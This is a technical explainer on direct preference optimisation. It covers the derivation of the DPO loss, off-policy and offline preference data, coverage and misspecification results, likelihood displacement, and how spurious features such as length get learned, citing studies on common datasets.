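# Off-policy preference data in direct preference optimisation: spurious features and overfitting

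## What is direct preference optimisation, and when is its data off-policy?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers then used to turn text predictors into assistants. RLHF trains a second network to score responses, then repeatedly generates text from the language model and adjusts the model towards higher scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the marked pairs with an ordinary classification loss, without a scoring network or any text generation during training.

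The method spread quickly. Lambert's RLHF textbook chapter, *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) proposes a refinement but still calls DPO's objective the foundation of modern preference alignment.

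A developer can train a model on downloaded comparisons between other models' responses, without collecting any judgements of the new model's own responses. The model can learn habits from such data that are common in preferred responses but are not why they were preferred. Training can also keep changing the model based on judgements of text it no longer produces.

### Comparisons, rewards and the RLHF objective

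Training starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, a network already trained to imitate example responses. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning terms, this distribution is a policy. DPO uses two copies of the SFT model. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, while training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the other copy, $\pi_\theta$.

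A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The label comes from a judge, who may be a person, a language model or a reward model (a network that scores responses). To learn from such labels, both RLHF and DPO usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the judge's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards:

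$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

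RLHF first fits a reward model to the pairs, choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. It then trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far it has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text used to train the reward model, whose scores are less reliable on other text.

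### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues began by solving the RLHF objective on paper. Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$ over the policy's responses. Now define a normaliser, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\big)$, and add and subtract its logarithm. For each prompt the expression becomes $\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$, where

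$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

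This solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. But the equation also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\Big]$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the judge's preferences that contains only probabilities a language model can compute. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and asks for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable, which gives the DPO loss:

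$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and the average is over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. This is the logistic loss of a binary classifier. Computing it requires four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the two policies. Lambert's summary of the original code is a handful of lines long.

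Rafailov and colleagues proved that the change of variables loses no generality, because the log-ratio form can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) restate that for DPO and RLHF to share an optimum, the Bradley–Terry model must fit the preferences perfectly and RLHF must have found the best reward function. However, the RLHF objective averages over responses sampled from the current policy, $y \sim \pi_\theta$, while the DPO loss averages over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, regardless of who or what wrote its responses.

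### Implicit reward and reward margin

The implicit reward of a response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The reward margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss on a pair is −log σ(margin).

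This example uses one preference pair and β = 0.1, the value that Guo, Zhang and colleagues used in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). Before training, the two policies are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, the same as for giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards become 0.069 and −0.069, the margin becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

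So a fourfold change in relative odds barely moves the loss. Reducing the loss to 0.1 takes a margin of 2.25, which means multiplying the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by about six billion. Small changes per token can add up to this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both responses are 200 tokens long, the model only has to raise the probability of each token in the chosen response, and lower that of each token in the rejected one, by a little under 6%.

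The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. The margin is also 0.139 if the chosen response's probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls to a quarter, or if the chosen one's halves and the rejected one's falls to an eighth. In the last case, the loss improves by the same amount even though the policy has become less likely to write the response that the judge preferred.

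Each training step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight of β × σ(−margin). The σ factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.465 after the change just described, and close to zero once the policy separates the pair by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The calculation, including the weight, uses no response outside the pair.

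### Who wrote the responses, and when did the judge see them?

"Off-policy" describes where the responses came from and "offline" describes when they were judged, though writing about DPO often treats the terms as synonyms. Data is on-policy if the current policy wrote both responses, and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, including another model or an earlier checkpoint of the same one. Data is offline if the judge labelled the pairs before training and the set then stayed fixed, and online if the judging continues during training. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and treats the origin of the text as more basic. Guo and colleagues instead define online learning to include fresh responses from the current policy, which is one way the two distinctions get merged.

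All four combinations can occur. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained summarisation models in two ways, which fill the offline column below. The "direct" version used human comparisons of summaries written by other models. For "sample-rank", they drew eight summaries per post from their own SFT model and had a ranking model sort them into pairs before training began. In the clearest online case, Guo and colleagues sampled two responses from the current policy at every step and had a larger language model pick the better one.

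| | Judged before training (offline) | Judged during training (online) |
|---|---|---|
| **Another model wrote the responses (off-policy)** | "Direct" training by Zhao and colleagues on other models' summaries | A live judge compares responses from a stronger model or an old checkpoint |
| **The policy wrote the responses (on-policy)** | "Sample-rank" training by Zhao and colleagues, at its first step | Step-by-step AI feedback in Guo and colleagues |

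The samples in the bottom-left cell come from the starting model, so they are on-policy only until the first update. After that, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated them. The top-right cell had few examples in 2024, when Guo and colleagues noted that mixing online and offline data was possible but rare.

Even with off-policy data, the "direct" models wrote summaries that beat the human-written references 83% of the time, compared with 82% to 86% for the "sample-rank" models. However, the ranking model that judged the summaries had also sorted some of the training pairs and picked the checkpoint used for the direct result. As direct training continued, the summaries kept getting longer without settling, and SLiC-HF suggests that learning from other models' text may have been the cause.

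Preference judgements can also be more or less recent. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to their labellers and retraining, and called this offline. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their models and data roughly once a week and called this online. Guo and colleagues collected new judgements at every step.

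### Two distribution shifts

Guo and colleagues split the gap between an off-policy dataset and the policy into two parts. The initial shift is the difference between ρ, the source of the dataset's responses, and $\pi_{\theta_0}$, the policy at the start of training. The gradual shift is the difference between $\pi_{\theta_0}$ and $\pi_{\theta_t}$, the policy after $t$ steps. A developer can avoid the initial shift by having the starting model generate the response pairs, but the gradual shift is unavoidable with a fixed dataset because training changes the policy.

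The original DPO experiments covered a range of initial shifts. In the method as Rafailov and colleagues outline it, the reference policy generates both responses. Their film-review task roughly followed this outline, and a sentiment classifier labelled the preferences. For summarisation, they reused comparisons between samples from a different but similarly trained model. For dialogue, they did not know which model had generated the responses, so they first fine-tuned their starting model on the chosen ones. This brings $\pi_{\theta_0}$ nearer to ρ, but it imitates only the chosen response in each pair and does not address the shift that arises during DPO training.

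To check that the initial shift is real, Guo and colleagues took summaries written by GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, and by PaLM 2-S, a later Google model, and computed the log-probability of each under GPT-2 Large. The PaLM summaries were clearly less probable. Total log-probability also falls as a text gets longer, so the gap is better evidence that a shift exists than of its size. The test did not measure the gradual shift.

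Feedback becomes stale when either shift grows so large that the current policy is unlikely to produce the responses in the dataset. Off-policy data need not be stale, since two similar models may write similar responses. RLHF partly shares this problem. Its policy is trained on its own fresh responses, but the reward model that scores them was trained on a fixed dataset, and Guo and colleagues point out that it may not generalise as the policy's responses change.

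### The common datasets

Much of the evidence on DPO comes from three preference datasets. The oldest is TL;DR, named after the summaries that Reddit users attach to long posts. Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries from the policy they were training, its starting version, various baseline models and the original posters, and paid labellers to pick the better of two. They released 64,832 comparisons; *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports about 92,000 in the version it used. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%), so another judge would label a fair share of the pairs differently.

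Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data consists of conversations between crowdworkers and language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the crowdworker saw two replies. Those working on helpfulness picked the more helpful and honest one. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply counts as chosen in training. Bai and colleagues gathered the data in three tranches. The first came from their initial models, the second contained replies that an early preference model (their name for a reward model) had helped select, and the third came from models they were updating weekly.

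Each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset has four responses written by different language models. GPT-4 scored all four together for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness (*UltraFeedback*, 2023). DPO needs pairs, so developers mostly use a "binarised" version of the dataset. The response with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three is picked at random as the rejected one, which gives about 61,000 training pairs (*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The two responses in a pair can therefore come from different models as well as differ in quality.

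Whether any of these collections is off-policy depends on the model being trained. The third Anthropic tranche was close to on-policy for the models Anthropic was training that week, but it is off-policy and offline for anyone who downloads it today to train a different model.

### Overfitting, over-optimisation and spurious features

A policy trained on comparisons overfits when it keeps improving on the training pairs while its own responses stop improving or get worse. In Guo and colleagues' TL;DR experiment, for instance, offline DPO's win rate (the share of comparisons its summaries won against the starting model's) fell sharply from around step 3,500.

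Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace one cause to the logistic loss. If judges prefer one response to another 80% of the time, the corresponding margin under the Bradley–Terry model is 1.39. But if the dataset contains only one verdict on that pair, the recorded preference is 100%. No finite margin can match that, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, whatever the value of β. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss that pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), the method behind SLiC-HF, uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the chosen response leads by a set amount.

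Over-optimisation is the fall in true quality when training pushes a policy too far against an imperfect measure of quality. To look for it, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. They called this overfitting, which overlaps with over-optimisation. But the policy learned from its own fresh responses throughout, so it was the preference model that failed to keep up.

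A spurious feature of a response predicts its label in the training data without making the response better, unlike a causal feature, such as a correct answer. If the strongest writer in a dataset happens to use many bullet points, bullet points will predict the label "chosen", and the policy can learn to favour them. The usual check for overfitting, which tests the policy on pairs held back from training, will not expose this. A policy that has memorised individual pairs does badly on the held-back pairs, but one that has learned to favour bullet points does well, because those pairs came from the same writers.

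## Why can a policy fit fixed comparisons and still go wrong on its own outputs?

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, but the policy assigns probability to every response it could write. This would do no harm, and the pairs could come from any model, if there were unlimited judgements, the comparisons covered every response, and the policy were flexible enough to represent the judges' true reward. Real datasets and models fall short of all three conditions, and each shortfall causes a different kind of problem.

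### The ideal case

Suppose that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward $r^*$, and that they judge each pair so often that the recorded preference rate equals the true probability. A pair's contribution to the loss is then smallest when the policy's reward margin equals the true difference in reward. If a policy gets every margin right, it minimises every pair's contribution, and therefore minimises their weighted sum whatever mix of pairs sets the weights.

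The margins then determine the whole policy if comparisons link every response to every other, directly or through a chain, because the margins fix the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses and all the probabilities must add up to 1. This policy is $\pi^*$, the solution of the RLHF objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accordingly state the equivalence of DPO and RLHF for pairs from a general "behaviour policy", which they distinguish from the reference policy.

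### A response that no judge has seen

Now drop the assumption that comparisons reach every response. Imagine a prompt with three possible responses. The dataset contains one pair, in which the judge chose A over B, and nobody has judged C. With β = 0.1, compare two policies, P and Q:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
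| Policy P | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 0.35 |
| Policy Q | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.595 | 1.21 |

Both policies make A eight times as probable as B, so both have a margin of 0.1 × log 8, or 0.208, and the same loss. But P usually produces A, the response the judge preferred, while Q produces C 91% of the time. Q's implicit rewards are −0.16 for A, −0.37 for B and +0.15 for C, so C ranks first even though there is no evidence about it.

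On-policy sampling would quickly expose this problem. If Q generated pairs for a judge, 99% of the pairs with two different responses would include C, and if the judge rejected C, training would lower its probability again. Even the reference policy would include C in 36% of its pairs. In a real language model, C corresponds to almost all possible text, and a fixed dataset samples only a tiny part of it.

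The loss permits Q, but training may not reach it. If the policy kept a separate adjustable score for each response, a gradient step on this pair would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was eight times as probable as B, the policy would be at about (0.77, 0.10, 0.14), close to P. But a neural network computes all three scores from shared weights, so a step on A and B also changes C's score.

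In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) treat each comparison as one equation on a vector with an entry for every prompt and response. There are far fewer comparisons than entries, so the policy can change in many directions without changing the loss. They prove that, under mild conditions, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while putting weight on unseen responses. For example, if two judges disagree about whether A is better than B, a policy that gives A, B and an unseen response C probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) minimises the loss, and so does one that gives them (0.01, 0.01, 0.98).

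They also tested whether training reaches such solutions. They trained a recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a small decision tree, which had three actions at each step to imitate writing text token by token. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto paths outside the pair.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a sharper counterexample. Their reference policy assigns three responses the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the only comparison prefers the first response to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, so (0.1, 0, 0.9) is a solution. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF, cannot reach this solution, because the RLHF solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor and the third response's reference probability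 is zero. From this they prove that every policy PPO can produce from a learned reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but the converse is false.

In a further experiment with small networks, trained on eight prompts with eight responses each, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The separately trained reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect of this error on the policy.

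### Coverage, and a penalty that applies only to the data

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out a weakness in Xu and colleagues' counterexample. It lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by any amount, and it assumes a judge who always prefers the same response in a pair, which implies an infinite difference in reward. Song and colleagues therefore examine what happens when DPO has learned the reward almost perfectly on the responses that the data covers.

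A policy can fail even when its implicit reward is only slightly wrong. Suppose the reference policy produces only two of three responses, and DPO's implicit reward for each of those two is too low by $\delta$. Their probabilities under the policy are then $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times what they should be, and the missing probability goes to the third response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 9.5% of the total. Since the reference policy gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

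To rule this out, DPO needs what Song and colleagues call global coverage. For every policy $\pi$, including ones that training would never produce, the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ must stay below some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$. They assume here that the reference policy wrote the dataset, so the condition says that the data gives reasonable weight to every possible response. RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, with a constant $C_{\text{KL}}$ that is never larger. If $J$ is the RLHF objective under the true reward and ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, the guarantees are

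$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

Song and colleagues call RLHF an online method, although in their analysis it receives no new preference judgements. Its advantage over DPO is that it samples new text from the current policy and can measure both the reward and the KL divergence on that text.

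The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy close to the reference if the reward is bounded. The reference policy is a candidate solution with a KL divergence of zero, so the RLHF solution must score at least as well on the penalised objective. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference can gain at most 2R in reward, so the KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. DPO has no such limit. The reference policy enters its loss only through the log-ratios of the responses in the dataset, and neither $\pi_\theta(C)$ nor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)$ appears in the loss of the three-response example. β therefore restrains the policy only on the data. HyPO, the fix proposed by Song and colleagues, adds the KL penalty back by sampling from the policy during training.

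The theorem is more useful for ranking the two methods than for predicting how badly either will do. If each token in a 200-token response has probability one half under the reference policy, the whole response has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. $C_{\text{glo}}$ is then at least $10^{60}$, and the guarantee for DPO is vacuous. The guarantee for RLHF may be loose too. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, and Song and colleagues note that even a bounded divergence can allow exponentially large probability ratios. Their result also requires the reward model's outputs to be bounded, which developers usually ensure by clipping or normalising them.

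### One verdict per pair

Even if the dataset covered every response, it would usually contain just one judgement of each pair. The preferred response then wins 100% of the recorded comparisons, and DPO can match that rate only with an infinite reward margin between the two responses. The optimal policy for such data therefore gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as the recorded preferences approach certainty.

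A few more judgements would not reliably help. If 80% of judges would prefer A to B, three judges will still all agree 52% of the time. A single judge will prefer B one time in five, and the loss then favours an infinite margin in the wrong direction.

With a higher β, the policy moves less to reach the same loss, but the problem remains. Reducing the loss on a pair to 0.01 takes a margin of 4.6, which corresponds to a gap between the two log-ratios of 46 at β = 0.1 and 9.2 at β = 0.5.

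The reward model in RLHF is also trained on comparisons that were each judged only once. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF overfits less because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and never outputs the enormous rewards that the data implies. DPO has no separate reward model that could underfit in this way, although developers can stop training early.

Song and colleagues' objection to the counterexample by Xu and colleagues is also weaker when each pair has only one verdict. Real judges do waver, but with one verdict per pair, the loss is the same as if the judges always gave that verdict. In the three-response example, the loss approaches zero as B's probability approaches zero, whether A's probability is 0.8 or 0.08.

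### A policy that cannot express the true reward

Unlimited judgements of every pair would remove both of these problems, but DPO could still fail, because the argument for the ideal case also assumed that a single policy can get every margin right. Gopalan, in the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, calls the model this assumption requires "tabular". Training could adjust such a model's probability for any response to any prompt without disturbing the rest. A real model has billions of weights, but there are vastly more possible prompts and responses, so it can represent only some of the conceivable patterns of implicit rewards.

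Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of answers it can give. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then picks the closest answer available, and that the mix of training pairs defines what "closest" means. With unlimited judgements, DPO finds the reward function $r$ that minimises

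$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

among those that the policy can express. Here $n$ is the number of times the dataset compares two responses, $p^*$ is the true preference probability and $p_r$ is the one that $r$ implies. If the true reward is expressible, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the frequent comparisons well at the expense of the rare ones.

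Their example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 3 (best), 2 (middling) and 1 (worst). The policy has a single weight θ, which starts at zero. The probabilities of the best, middling and worst responses are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so raising the middling response always lowers the best one. Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for large β, but this policy is simple enough to solve at β = 1:

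| Training data or objective | θ | Best | Middling | Worst | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare middling with worst | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare best with middling | −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
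| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

If nearly all the pairs compare the middling response with the worst one, DPO learns that comparison correctly, but in doing so it makes the middling response seven times as probable as the best one. The policy ends up worse than before training. This can happen even when every label is correct, and more data of the same kind would not help. A different mix of the same three comparisons improves the policy.

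The choice of models that wrote the responses matters here because it determines which comparisons are frequent. In this example, the starting policy would generate the three comparisons in equal numbers, so on-policy data would help. But DPO would still fall short of the RLHF solution, because fresh samples do not make the policy more expressive.

The starting policy also gives every response a probability of one third, which satisfies global coverage with a constant of 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to find the best policy. This does not contradict the theorem by Song and colleagues, because they assume that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses. In the failing case, the implicit reward is far off. It is 2 higher for the middling response than for the best one, when it should be 1 lower.

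A language model has too few weights to express every reward function, but we can't tell from the number of weights how far human preferences lie from the nearest reward function it can express. The example with one weight and three responses is constructed to make that distance large, so it can't show how much of a real model's failure comes from misspecification.

### Why the chosen response can become less probable

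The arguments so far concern where training would end. The steps along the way have a peculiarity of their own, which is that the chosen response often loses probability. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights, and $m$ for the reward margin. The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big)$$

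A small step of size η against this gradient changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives a multiple of $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows as intended. But if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response's probability falls, and the rejected one's falls further. This happens when the two responses depend on the weights in similar ways and the rejected one has the larger gradient. A response that the model already considers very likely has a small gradient, so fine-tuning on the chosen responses beforehand can create these conditions.

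Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can occur with one prompt and one-word answers. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt, with ten runs for each pair of answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to an average low of 0.01. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

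A model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's vector with an internal summary of the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts this summary in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels most of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning. Scores then rise most for the tokens whose vectors best match what remains, which can include "Yes".

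Displacement, where training lowers the probability of the preferred response, can be harmless if the probability moves to responses with the same meaning. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" gained probability.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that estimates how much displacement a pair will cause. It sums the model's hidden embeddings over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. This has the same form as the condition on $g_w$ and $g_l$. They trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in the higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the low-scoring ones. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response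 was often longer than the chosen one.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, offer a different account, based on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

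The rejected response's derivative is larger by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l)$, which is 8 for policy P. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit (if β is below 1) while the chosen one's vanishes. Yan and colleagues infer that DPO ends up merely suppressing rejected responses. The chosen response shares many tokens with the rejected one, so its probability falls too, and the lost probability spreads over unseen responses.

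They saw this sequence in a small network with four prompts and ten responses. The chosen responses first became more likely and then less likely, while the two responses outside the dataset became more likely. Their account also suggests that on-policy pairs have an advantage, because a rejected response that the policy wrote starts with a higher probability and so takes longer to reach the region where the chosen response's derivative vanishes.

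But the imbalance depends partly on the choice of variables. An optimiser adjusts weights, not probabilities, and the loss's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. Both shrink as the margin grows. The chosen response loses probability because it overlaps with the rejected one, as both Yan et al. and Razin et al. argue. Razin et al. also find that the direction of the update determines which tokens gain probability, so the lost probability need not disperse at random.

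Chosen responses normally lose some probability during training. Rafailov and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that if the reference policy already writes responses like the chosen ones, the average log-ratio of the chosen responses is roughly minus the KL divergence of the reference policy from the trained one, so it has to fall as the policy changes. Probability can also move to responses better than any in the dataset. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features. The training comparisons covered only 50 of the responses, and the best response was not among them. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the unseen best one, because the features that predicted preference in the data also predicted it elsewhere.

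Razin and colleagues show the harmful case in a safety experiment with pairs that were on-policy when training began. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated two responses to each unsafe request, and an automated judge marked refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs cut the model's refusal rate on the same requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. The smaller Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. When the pairs instead came from a range of other models and were labelled by people, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rates did not collapse. The harmful pairs came from the model itself, and two samples from one model are often nearly alike.

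## Under what conditions does DPO give weight to a spurious feature?

In the refusal pairs that made Llama-3's training go wrong, the two responses were too similar, but in most preference pairs they differ in many ways at once. A judge may choose a response because its answer is correct, but that response may also be longer, more polite and formatted as a list, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered.

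According to the main theorem in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026), DPO trained on such pairs will almost always give some weight to a spurious feature that is more common in chosen responses or correlated with a causal feature. The equations behind the theorem support a narrower condition, that the feature must help predict the label after the policy has accounted for the causal features.

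### DPO as logistic regression

Suppose a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, describes each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Some of the numbers measure causal features, such as correctness, and the rest measure spurious ones, such as length. In a log-linear policy, a response's probability is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))$, so each feature has a single weight in $\theta$. Training can change the weights but not the features. If length has a weight of 0.5, one more unit of length multiplies a response's odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

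The reference policy has the same form, with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. Write $\tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the change that training makes, and $\Delta\phi$ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The normalising constants cancel, the reward margin becomes $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi$, and the DPO loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi\big)$$

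This is logistic regression on feature differences. If the margins are small, two averages over the training pairs determine the result:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

The vector μ measures how much more of each feature the chosen responses have. The matrix Σ measures how large the differences are and which ones occur together. Swapping the labels on a pair reverses the sign of Δφ, which changes μ but not Σ. So Σ depends only on the responses, while μ also depends on which response the judge chose in each pair.

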